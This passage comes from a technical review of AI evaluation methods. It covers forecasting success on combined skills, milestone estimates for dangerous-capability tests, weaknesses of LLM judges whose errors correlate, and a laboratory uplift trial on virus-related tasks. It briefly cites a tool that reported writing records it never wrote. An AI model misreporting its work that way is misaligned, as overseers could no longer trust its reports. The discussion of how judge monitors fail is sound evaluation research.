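| Product of success rates measured in combination | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
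| Logistic model, number of instructions only | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic model, number and type of instructions | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The first two rows both assume independence and differ only in whether each instruction's success rate comes from prompts with that instruction alone or from prompts with several. Measuring the rates in combination removes most of the error, so in this benchmark interference caused much more of the error than dependence did. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its code within a maximum line length 97% of the time when this was the only rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others.

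The second row uses rates from tests of prompts with ten instructions, so it isn't a forecast from single skills. The logistic model needs such tests too, but it did about as well on the writing tasks with only the number of instructions as input. None of the models included interactions between pairs, so the results don't show whether including them would help.

These small errors apply to the average success rate at each number of instructions. A logistic model whose only input is the number of instructions gives the same forecast for every set of five instructions, so it can't identify an unusually hard set. The test data also had only about 109 writing prompts for each number. With a true success rate near 50%, random variation alone would make even a perfect forecast miss by about four points on average, so this test was unlikely to show smaller errors.

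*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) gives more direct evidence on dependence because it checks three requirements on the same answers. Averaged over 20 models, 90.5% of answers were in the right language, 89.3% had the right meaning, 88.0% met the formal constraints, and 74.5% met all three requirements. Multiplying the three individual rates gives 71.1%, which is about three points too low but much closer than the lowest rate, 88.0%. Differences between strong and weak models may explain part of that gap, in the same way as differences between easy and hard tasks.

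### The weakest-skill rule

The best-known evidence for the weakest-skill rule comes from *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 models released by 2024 on seven single abilities, such as coding, reasoning and Spanish, and on seven pairs of abilities. Each ability and each pair had 100 prompts. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 to 100.

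In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two single abilities differed by more than three points. In 38 of these cases, the score for the pair was below both single scores, and in the other 20 it was between them but closer to the lower one. So the lower score was more often an upper limit than an accurate forecast. The product rule doesn't apply here because these scores are average ratings rather than success rates.

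Harder prompts may explain part of the shortfall. Most pairs had their own prompts, but for reasoning in Spanish the researchers translated their English reasoning prompts. In the published results, this pair scores on average only 1.3 points below the weaker of its two abilities, whereas coding with long documents scores 8.9 points below. Its gap may also be smaller because reasoning in Spanish is an easier combination.

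Zhong and colleagues then changed the instructions given to two models to see how the single-skill and combined scores moved together. One change raised Claude 3 Haiku's reasoning score by 2.9 points but lowered its score on image recognition, its weaker ability, by 1.0, and its score on reasoning about images fell by 3.5. In ten cases, one ability improved while the other declined. In nine of those, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability.

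### Skills that work alone and fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* provides the strongest evidence of interference. It is the source of the earlier example, in which models could apply two digit-manipulation skills in successive calls but not in a single call. For instance, the first skill shifts 26647378 one place to the left, giving 66473782, and the second swaps neighbouring digits, giving 66747328. The researchers compared accuracy in a single call with the product of the accuracies on each skill alone. For all four base models, accuracy was significantly below the product on all 27 ordered pairs of skills.

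A second experiment used skills that edit a name or a total in a record. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model was at least 90% accurate on each skill alone. If the skills didn't interfere with each other, such a model would get at least 80% right on the pair, however its errors on the two skills were related. But average accuracy in one call was between 1.1% and 7.6%. When the skills were split across two calls, it was at least 99%, so multiplying the single-skill rates may work well for an agent that applies its skills in separate steps.

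Knowing that two skills combine well may not help when one of them changes. On two of the base models, the researchers retrained digit skills alongside particular partners, and median accuracy on the pairs reached 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced the partners with separately trained versions of the same skills, accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement was at least 90% accurate alone. Predictions based on interactions estimated with the old versions would have been very inaccurate for the new ones.

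Each skill in these experiments was a short block of numbers that the researchers trained and inserted into the model's input. Agents more often load skills as written instructions, which interfered less. When a seven-billion-parameter model received the record-editing skills as documents, its accuracy in one call was within ten points of its accuracy in two calls for 17 of 29 pairs.

Written skills can still interfere with each other. *SkillFusion* (2026) reports that agents on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet tasks, did worse with several skill files simply joined together than with no skill file. After a procedure had reconciled the files, the agents did better than with the best single skill for each task. The success rate of a combination can therefore depend on how the skills are combined, which single-skill results don't show.

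Sometimes performance on single skills falls while performance on their combination rises. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models by giving them examples of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with examples of both together. For this combination, the correct answer to "Rich Humble" is "Proud Poor". Adding examples of the combined task improved performance on that task but lowered accuracy on the simple tasks, so both the product rule and the weakest-skill rule would have wrongly predicted a decline on the combined task.

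Adding examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combined task. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, especially when the prompt had more examples of that operation. Most of these models are old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

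### The milestone method

Evaluators sometimes want to know the probability that an agent will complete a task so hard that it almost never succeeds. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *milestone method* for tests of dangerous capabilities. The evaluator divides a task into ordered steps, runs the agent several times on each step from a prepared starting state, and multiplies the steps' success rates.

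Each rate measures how often the agent completes a step after completing the earlier ones, so the method doesn't assume that the steps are independent. It gives the right probability if every successful run passes through the milestones in order and the prepared states are like those the agent would reach on its own.

Testing each step separately can save many runs. If a task has two steps with a 5% success rate each, the agent completes the whole task once in 400 runs on average. A hundred full runs would include no successes 78% of the time. A hundred runs of each step give an estimate of the whole-task success rate with about a tenth of the variance of an estimate from a hundred full runs.

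Researchers tested the method in 2024 on ten multi-step tasks, mostly using GPT-4o, with 100 runs for each step. When they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order, the estimates were consistent with the true rates on nine of the ten. But when they counted every run with the right final answer, the method clearly underestimated success, and on seven tasks the true rate was outside the 97.5% interval.

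Results on single skills underestimate performance on combinations because agents can skip a step, guess its result or take another route. On one maths problem, the model worked in marathons per hour instead of the expected kilometres per hour. Many real tasks, such as building a website, allow far more routes than these tests did, so the underestimate could be larger for them.

Prepared states can also make an estimate too high. On one task, the agent's own solutions to the first step were usually poor. When the researchers started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the method estimated a 4.3% success rate, but the agent completed the task 1% of the time.

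An agent in use may also try many times, which makes its success on combined tasks harder to predict. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 1% success rate per try, and the agent has 100 tries in total across both steps. Its chance of completing the task is about 1% if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but 26% if it keeps its progress.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure when every test run fails. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The failures support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts if the agent loses all its progress after each failure, but for only ten attempts if it keeps its progress.

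Both figures assume that the agent's success rate at a milestone will never be higher in use than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The test doesn't check this. Suppose an agent finds a workable approach in 10% of its campaigns and succeeds at every step in those, but fails at every step in the rest. Testing each of two milestones in fresh campaigns would give 10% for both, and the product would be 1%. But the agent would complete the task in 10% of campaigns, because the approach that works for the first milestone also works for the second.

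### Choosing which capabilities to test next

An evaluator who can test only some capabilities can use earlier results to choose which one to test next, which is called *active learning*. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) tried this on 78 mathematical capabilities, such as solving linear equations. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed the capabilities and wrote roughly 109 problems for each.

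The researchers used a text encoder to turn each capability's description into a list of numbers, then reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional map. Capabilities with similar descriptions should be close together. They then fitted a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score at any point from the scores at nearby points, with more uncertainty the further away those points are.

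The paper compares two rules for choosing which capability to test next. One picks the capability with the most uncertain forecast. The other picks the one whose result should most reduce the average uncertainty about the remaining capabilities. An isolated capability might have the most uncertain forecast, but testing one in the middle of a cluster would improve more forecasts.

The researchers set aside half the capabilities to measure forecast errors. For the model o3-mini, both rules reduced these errors at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. The main experiment compares the rules only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either would save over random choice.

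They also solved 180 of the generated problems by hand and found eight wrong reference answers. An automatic check had caught seven of the eight, but it had also rejected 14 correct answers, which removed good problems from the test.

The same approach could help choose combinations, but it assumes that similar descriptions mean similar scores. In the digit experiments, replacing a skill with another version of itself reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 12.7%. A map based on descriptions would put both versions at the same point. The forecasts therefore need their own test on randomly chosen combinations.

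### Holding out combinations and skills

A fair test of a predictor requires results that weren't used to fit it. The easiest test holds out combinations of skills that also appear, in other combinations, in the fitting data. If an evaluator holds out a random fifth of the 1,140 sets of three tools, each tool still appears in about 137 of the sets used for fitting, so the predictor has plenty of evidence about how each tool behaves alongside others.

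A harder test holds out every set that includes a particular skill. Holding out the calendar, for example, removes 171 sets, and the predictor's only information about the calendar is the agent's success rate when using it alone. Repeating this for each of the 20 tools gives 3,420 forecasts, but they cover only 20 held-out tools, so the error bars should reflect differences between tools.

In the digit experiments, skills retrained alongside particular partners had a median accuracy of 98.0% with those partners and 0% with operations left out of the retraining. Using the first figure to estimate the second would have overstated accuracy by 98 percentage points.

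Harada and colleagues used an easier test. They kept the sets of instructions used for fitting and testing separate only for prompts with five writing instructions or three coding rules, and every instruction in the test also appeared in the fitting data. They also tested whether their logistic model could forecast results for longer lists than those it was fitted on. The average error for ten instructions was 3 points when the model was fitted on results for up to nine instructions, 9 points for up to seven, and 15 points for up to five.

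The choice between these tests should depend on how people will use the predictor. If a company has a fixed set of tools, holding out combinations is enough. If it expects to add tools, it also needs to know the predictor's error on tools that were in none of the combinations used to fit it.

### Separating forecast error from test noise

An evaluator can compare a forecast only with the success rate in a limited number of runs, so part of any difference comes from chance. Suppose p is the true success rate, f is the forecast and x is the rate in n independent runs that played no part in fitting the predictor. The average squared difference is

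E(x − f)² = (p − f)² + p(1 − p)/n

The first term is the squared forecast error and the second is test noise. With ten runs per combination and true rates near 50%, the noise is 0.25/10 = 0.025. Even a perfect predictor would have a root-mean-square error of about 16 percentage points.

If the observed root-mean-square error is 20 points, the average squared difference is 0.04. Subtracting the 0.025 due to sampling noise leaves 0.015, so the forecast error is about 12 points. When the true rates aren't all near 50%, the evaluator can estimate the noise for each combination as x(1 − x)/(n − 1), where x is the observed success rate and n is the number of trials, and subtract the average of these estimates instead.

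If errors roughly follow a bell curve, 50 held-out combinations give a 95% interval of zero to about 18 points around the corrected figure of 12. With 200 combinations, the interval narrows to about 8 to 15 points.

The calculation also assumes that the ten runs use ten different tasks, drawn at random from those that need the combination. Ten runs of a single task measure only the agent's reliability on that task. If that task is unusually hard, the agent's low pass rate on it looks like forecast error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction for benchmarks, where pass rates vary between tasks both because each task has few runs and because the agent's true chance of success differs.

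### Calibration, Brier scores and missed capabilities

Forecasts can correlate strongly with results and still be inaccurate. Harada and colleagues measured success rates on single writing instructions. The product of those rates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true rates for combined instructions, but it was wrong by 34 points on average at ten instructions. Adding instructions lowers both the product, which then includes more rates, and the true success rate, so the two correlate even when the forecasts are far too high.

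*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the product of an agent's stated confidences at each step seemed to be a good way to identify failed runs, but mostly measured the number of steps. On the ALFWorld benchmark, the product still ranked failed runs below successful ones at least 92% of the time after the researchers replaced the confidences with random numbers.

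A predictor is *calibrated* if combinations with a forecast of 70% succeed about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast level. In the same study, GPT-5.1 was consistently overconfident about its own success, by an average of 24 to 66 points depending on the method and benchmark. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor can be no help in telling combinations apart if it gives every combination the overall average success rate.

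The *Brier score* also rewards a predictor for telling them apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome of each run, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the run succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

The Brier score needs a baseline, because chance keeps even forecasts of the true success rates from scoring zero. Suppose the true rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between combinations. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, and forecasting every true rate scores 0.21. A predictor with a root-mean-square error of 12 points scores about 0.225, a small drop from 0.25 but more than 60% of the possible improvement.

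*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) compared its statistical model of agents' abilities with a baseline that used each agent's overall success rate to forecast results on new tasks. The model consistently had a better Brier score, but it was wrong about an agent that could keep track of hidden objects only when they were under cups. The model had no variable for the type of task, so it counted the agent's failures on other types as evidence that the agent lacked the ability altogether.

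Decisions often depend on whether a success rate is above some threshold, such as 20% on a dangerous combination. For these decisions, the most important error is the *miss rate*, the share of cases above the threshold that the predictor puts below it. If an agent is above the threshold on 40 of 200 held-out combinations and the predictor puts 10 of those 40 below it, the miss rate is 25%. If the predictor also correctly puts 140 others below the threshold, only 10 of its 150 below-threshold forecasts are wrong, or 7%. Reporting only the 7% would hide the 25% miss rate.

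The product rule can cause such misses when successes tend to occur together. In the earlier *ComplexIF* example, the rule predicted a success rate below 4% when the true rate was 12.5%, so an evaluator using a 10% threshold would have wrongly judged the models incapable. Interference between skills causes the opposite mistake of judging an incapable agent capable, which matters more to someone who wants to rely on the agent for useful work.

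Test noise affects the miss rate too. If an agent's true success rate on a combination is 25%, it will succeed at most once in ten runs about 24% of the time. With a threshold of 20%, the test would wrongly classify the agent as incapable in those cases, and a predictor that made the same mistake would appear to be right. Combinations near the threshold therefore need more runs. The evaluator also needs enough capable cases to estimate the miss rate. With only 12, a predictor that correctly identifies all of them could still have a true miss rate as high as 22%.

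## What can be estimated when ground truth is too costly or missing?

Checking a judge or a predictor requires some cases with trusted outcomes. An evaluator may have few or none because experts are too expensive, nobody can tell whether an answer is right, or finding out would be dangerous. Any estimate must then use assumptions in place of the missing labels, and it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

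### Bounds from an assumed range of accuracy

Suppose a judge passes 30% of a model's outputs. The evaluator has no labels, but experience with similar tasks suggests that the judge's sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 90%. The misclassification correction turns these ranges into bounds on the true success rate.

The true success rate is lowest if the judge passes every success and also 10% of the failures, which gives (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 22%. It is highest if the judge never passes a failure and misses 20% of the successes, which gives 0.30/0.80 = 37.5%. Neither figure includes sampling error. Judging more outputs reduces the sampling error, but narrowing the 15-point gap requires more information about the judge's error rates.

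Bounds like these can sometimes show which of two models is better. If the judge passes 40% of a second model's outputs, that model's true success rate is between 33% and 50%. This range overlaps the first model's, so either model could be better if the judge's error rates differ between them. The second model would need a pass rate of about 44% before its lead was certain.

At high k, where models fail most tasks, the bounds often include zero. If the judge passes only 5% of outputs, its specificity must be at least 95%, because a less specific judge would pass more than that even if the model always failed. The true success rate is then between 0% and 6.25%, and every pass could be a mistake. An expert might settle whether the model can do the task at all by checking a few of the passed outputs, since one confirmed success would show that it can.

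### Inferring accuracy from agreement

An evaluator with several judges can try to infer their accuracy from how often they agree. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, do this for pass-or-fail verdicts with the earlier relation between disagreement and error rates. If e₁ and e₂ are two judges' error rates and e₁₂ is the share of cases on which both are wrong, their agreement rate is

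a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

If their errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Two judges give one equation with two unknowns. A third judge brings the total to three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first judge is

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose every pair of judges agrees on 82% of cases. Each bracket on the right is 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the error rate is either 10% or 90%. If we assume the judges do better than chance, each is 90% accurate. The judges don't have to be equally accurate. Agreement rates of 86%, 77% and 74% imply accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%.

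Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, call this solution incorrect. That seems too strong, because the solution follows from the stated assumption, but they have found a weakness. Judges can work separately and still have correlated errors if they all find true successes harder to grade than failures. For the formula to hold, each judge generally needs to be wrong equally often on successes and failures (*balanced errors*).

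Evaluations with many skills often violate this condition. The earlier judge, which was right 95% of the time on each skill, passed only 60% of fully correct outputs at k = 10 and very few incorrect ones. If three such judges never pass an incorrect output and half the outputs are correct, each judge is 80% accurate, but the formula estimates 86%.

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model for estimating how accurately doctors diagnose patients from medical charts. The model does not require balanced errors. It gives each judge a separate sensitivity and specificity, and assumes that verdicts are independent given the true label. The usual fitting method starts by guessing the labels, often by majority vote. It then estimates each judge's error rates as if the guesses were right, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is a success, and repeats both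 steps until the estimates stabilize.

Suppose three judges each have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and two of them pass an output that the third fails. If half of all outputs succeed, that output has a 90% chance of being a success. If only 10% of all outputs succeed, the chance is 50%, so a majority vote would be wrong in about half of such cases.

*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) solves the same equations exactly. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns sum to one, which leaves seven equations for seven unknowns: the success rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The equations have two mirror-image solutions. For example, if 40% of outputs succeed and a judge has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the verdicts fit equally well with a 60% success rate, 20% sensitivity and 10% specificity. The evaluator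 has to know which solution is more plausible.

The method worked fairly well on 20,000 US census records, where three small neural networks predicted whether people had a job. One of the two answers was correct for 2,000 records. The algebraic method estimated 1,776, while majority voting gave 3,583. But Corrada-Emmanuel had made the networks' errors nearly independent by training each network on separate records and features, after trying about 100 ways of dividing up the features. Evaluators who use off-the-shelf language models as judges can't train them this way.

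The algebraic solution also contains a square root, so it can produce irrational rates. If the errors on a test are exactly independent, every rate must be a ratio of whole numbers. An irrational rate therefore proves that the errors are not exactly independent. Corrada-Emmanuel presents this as a built-in warning, but it is probably too sensitive to be useful, because even judges with no tendency to err together will rarely have a correlation of exactly zero on a finite test.

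### When judges fail together

These methods can give badly wrong estimates when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are all wrong on a tenth of the cases and are 90% accurate on the rest, with independent errors. Each is right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. They always agree on the shared failures, and each pair agrees on 82% of the other cases, so each pair agrees on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 83.8% overall. The shared failures therefore raise the formula's estimate of accuracy from 90% to 91%, while lowering the true accuracy from 90% to 81%.

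If half the outputs succeed and the judges' errors are balanced, three independent judges with 91% accuracy would produce each pattern of verdicts exactly as often as these three do. No analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases, however many outputs the judges grade. Dawid and Skene's model would also estimate these judges' accuracy at 91%.

Platanios and colleagues also propose a method for dependent errors. It selects the error rates that fit the observed agreement while keeping the errors as close to independent as possible. Its estimates were within a few percentage points of the truth on two real datasets. In this example, though, an independent solution fits the data, so the method would select it and give 91% again.

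A fourth judge with the same weakness would help very little. Four independent judges, each 91% accurate, would split three to one on 27.2% of cases, and four judges with the shared failures would do so on 26.6%. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error of either percentage is about 1.4 points, more than twice the difference between them.

Shared errors of this size are common among language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. Ten judges based on five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the design effect formula, they provide about as much information about the average error rate as 3.5 independent judges.

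Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91% to 93% accurate on 400 comparisons from a general benchmark. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If each judge were 92% accurate and each pair had that correlation, estimating accuracy from their agreement as if their errors were independent would give about 97%. On 300 comparisons about safety, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The same calculation would give 91%, an overestimate of 20 points.

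Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which make every judge look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation between the ten open-model judges. This is less reassuring for the stronger judges, which disagree with the labels on only about 8% of the general comparisons, so even a few wrong labels could account for much of their correlation.

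Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Errors correlated about as strongly between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same company, but both papers found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07, so weaker judges add more independent evidence but also more mistakes. A majority vote of six frontier and five open judges was 91.5% accurate on the general comparisons, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

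Judges have more ways to make the same mistake when a task combines many skills. Each skill may have an unusual form that every judge misreads, and judges with similar training may all make the same wrong choice when criteria conflict, as they did over the red herring in Skill-Mix. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that even two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. It suggests that possible causes include literal reading and unstated conventions. A task that combines many skills is likely to involve more such conventions.

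Suppose each skill in a task has an independent 2% chance of triggering a mistake that all three judges share. On tasks without such a mistake, the judges err independently and each is 90% accurate, regardless of the number of skills k.

| k | Tasks with a shared mistake | True accuracy of each judge | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 88% | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 86% | 90% |
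| 5 | 10% | 81% | 91% |
| 10 | 18% | 74% | 92% |

As k rises, the judges get worse, but the estimate of their performance based on agreement improves slightly. An evaluator who relied on agreement would conclude that the judges handle complex tasks well.

### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement between judges is stronger evidence than agreement, because two judges who give opposite verdicts on an output can't both be right. If two judges disagree on 20% of outputs, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, whether or not their errors are independent.

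Pass rates alone can show that a judge is inaccurate. Suppose two judges both have a sensitivity and specificity of at least t, and the model's true success rate is θ. The stricter judge must pass at least tθ of the outputs, and the more lenient one must fail at least t(1 − θ). These shares add up to at least t, so the two pass rates can't differ by more than 1 − t. If the evaluator requires 90% sensitivity and specificity, a gap of more than ten percentage points proves that at least one judge doesn't meet that requirement.

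Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to 281 arithmetic answers from PaLM 2, an older Google model. Mistral Large accepted 254 of the answers and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 47, a gap of 74 percentage points. At least one of the two models must therefore have had a sensitivity or specificity of 26% or less. According to the answer key, Mistral Large rejected only 26 of the 237 wrong answers, or 11%.

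The same rule applies to the two judges in Skill-Mix, one of which passed 28% of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's combinations at k = 2 while the other passed 90%. If those percentages are taken at face value, at least one judge had a sensitivity or specificity of 38% or less.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends the check to judges who can also declare a tie. The paper applies it to 25 comparisons between two chatbots, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's human authors, and concludes that no answer key could make both graders right more than half the time on every type of verdict. The logic of the check is sound, but this conclusion appears to be mistaken, because the published counts also fit a key with 4 wins for the first chatbot, 16 for the second and 5 ties. Under that key, GPT-4 is right on 75%, 62.5% and 100% of the three types, in that order,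 and the human authors are right on 100%, 100% and 60%.

A check based on disagreement can't prove that judges are good, because judges that share every mistake never disagree.

### Adding a few labels

Labeling a small sample can reveal shared mistakes that the judges' verdicts alone can't, however many verdicts there are. In the example with shared failures on a tenth of cases, all three judges are wrong on 13% of the cases where they agree. If they were independent and 91% accurate, that figure would be about 0.1%. At the 13% rate, an evaluator who labels 30 randomly chosen unanimous cases has a 99% chance of finding at least one shared mistake. Labeling a random sample of 100 from all the cases would give an estimate of each judge's accuracy. If a judge is right on 81 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 72% to 88%, which excludes 91%.

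Evaluators can also combine labels with a large number of unlabelled cases. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* with semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME). They designed it for classifiers, which include judges that give each output a probability of success.

SSME treats each output as a point, with one coordinate for each judge's score. It assumes that successes form one cloud of points and failures another, without assuming a particular shape for either. Labelled outputs stay in the cloud that matches their label. For each unlabelled output, SSME estimates the probability that it is a success, then uses these probabilities to update the clouds, and repeats both steps. It then draws possible labels from the final probabilities many times and calculates each judge's accuracy against them.

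The researchers tested SSME on tasks such as predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, SSME reduced the error in estimates of accuracy and other measures by a factor of 5.1 on average, compared with using the labels alone. The next best method reduced it by a factor of 2.4. SSME's estimates of accuracy were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method.

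The advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows. For accuracy, it fell from a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels to 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. It was also smaller for text classifiers built from language models, averaging 2.3 across measures. These classifiers are closer to the judges used in skill evaluations.

SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so 20 labels from two-skill tasks wouldn't justify an estimate for five-skill tasks. It doesn't assume that the classifiers are independent, and those in the tests had average correlations of 0.53 to 0.93. But its estimate could still be wrong if the judges confidently make the same mistakes. A failed output that every judge confidently passes has scores like those of a true success, and only a label can reveal the failure. If a tenth of cases are shared failures, a random sample of 20 contains two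 on average, but has a 12% chance of containing none. Prediction-powered inference with the same 20 labels would be less precise, but it wouldn't depend on how the judges' scores cluster.

### When the true outcome is expensive or dangerous

For some tasks, even one reference label can take weeks of work or carry serious risks, so evaluators use a *proxy*, a faster or safer measurement that they hope will predict the outcome. They might run an agent in a simulated shop instead of a real one, or give a model a written test about laboratory work instead of measuring whether it helps people in a laboratory.

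A small study of the real outcome can validate a proxy, much as a few labels can validate a judge. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of simulated tasks, averaged over 500 combinations of tools. The evaluator picks 20 combinations at random and tests the agent on them in the real system, where its success rate averages 15 points lower than in simulation. The corrected estimate for all 500 is 45%. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across combinations, the 95% interval extends about 9 points on either side of that estimate.

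This works because the 20 combinations are a random sample of the 500. If the evaluator had validated the proxy only on easy or convenient combinations, the gap could be very different on the others. For example, the simulator might leave out a 5% chance that each tool fails, perhaps because of an expired login. The real success rate would then be 90% of the simulated one at k = 2, which may seem close enough, but only 66% at k = 8.

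One badly simulated tool can have a similar effect. The clinical tool described earlier reported writing records but wrote nothing. A simulator containing a tool like that could predict real performance well on every combination that only reads records, but fail to predict it on every combination that has to change one.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to evaluate because nobody should run the real task, even on a small sample. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) focus on *uplift*, the ratio of people's performance with an AI system to their performance with ordinary tools. They suggest describing each task by features such as the expertise and materials it needs, then testing whether uplift on safe tasks predicts uplift on similar tasks. In their worked example, a harmless protein-synthesis task has a similarity of 0.78 to a dangerous planning task, which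 gives it an 88% chance of being a valid proxy.

The paper says the numbers in that example are invented for illustration. With those numbers, even a task with no similarity would have a 68% chance of being valid. The standard for validity is also low, since a proxy with the required correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation in real uplift. The approach might be useful once researchers have data from many pairs of tasks, but they can collect those data only on tasks that are safe enough to run. Applying the result to dangerous tasks would require assuming that the features capture every difference that matters.

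### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that measure uplift in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

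The trial's main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

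The researchers then combined results from all five tasks in a hierarchical model, which estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It also estimates a different quantity, the uplift on one typical task. If success became 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three would become about 2.9 times as likely.

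The trial is large enough to reject the predicted completion rate for people with language models, but not the predicted uplift. In a companion study, biology experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 27% of people with language models would complete the three tasks, and 12% of those without. The observed rate with language models was 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, so the 27% forecast was much too high. But the two forecasts together imply a 2.25-fold uplift, which is inside the trial's interval.

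For the same reason, the laboratory trial can't validate most written proxies. Vaccaro and colleagues list an Anthropic test that scored people on reconstructing a virus and found an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4, a model that participants in the trial could use. The trial's intervals include both 1.82 and 1, so they are compatible with the proxy being about right and with language models giving no help. They exclude a fivefold average uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. Detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

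Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores may overstate how much language models help novices in practice. Their results varied by task. With language models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, and the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for that task. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and slightly fewer people finished with language models than without. An evaluator who had validated a written test against cell growth alone might have wrongly concluded that it predicted real uplift on the full combination of tasks.

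Partial progress gave more information than final success. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although these steps aren't independent evidence because the same people took them in sequence. Measuring such steps is a sensible way to learn more from a small, expensive study, as long as progress on early steps leads to later success.

The trial also left out parts of the real problem, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. The models were from mid-2025, and newer models or users with more practice could produce a larger effect. Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting new models' uplift from their benchmark scores and occasionally checking the forecasts with human trials. That requires trials of several generations of models,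 because one trial can't show how uplift changes as the scores rise.
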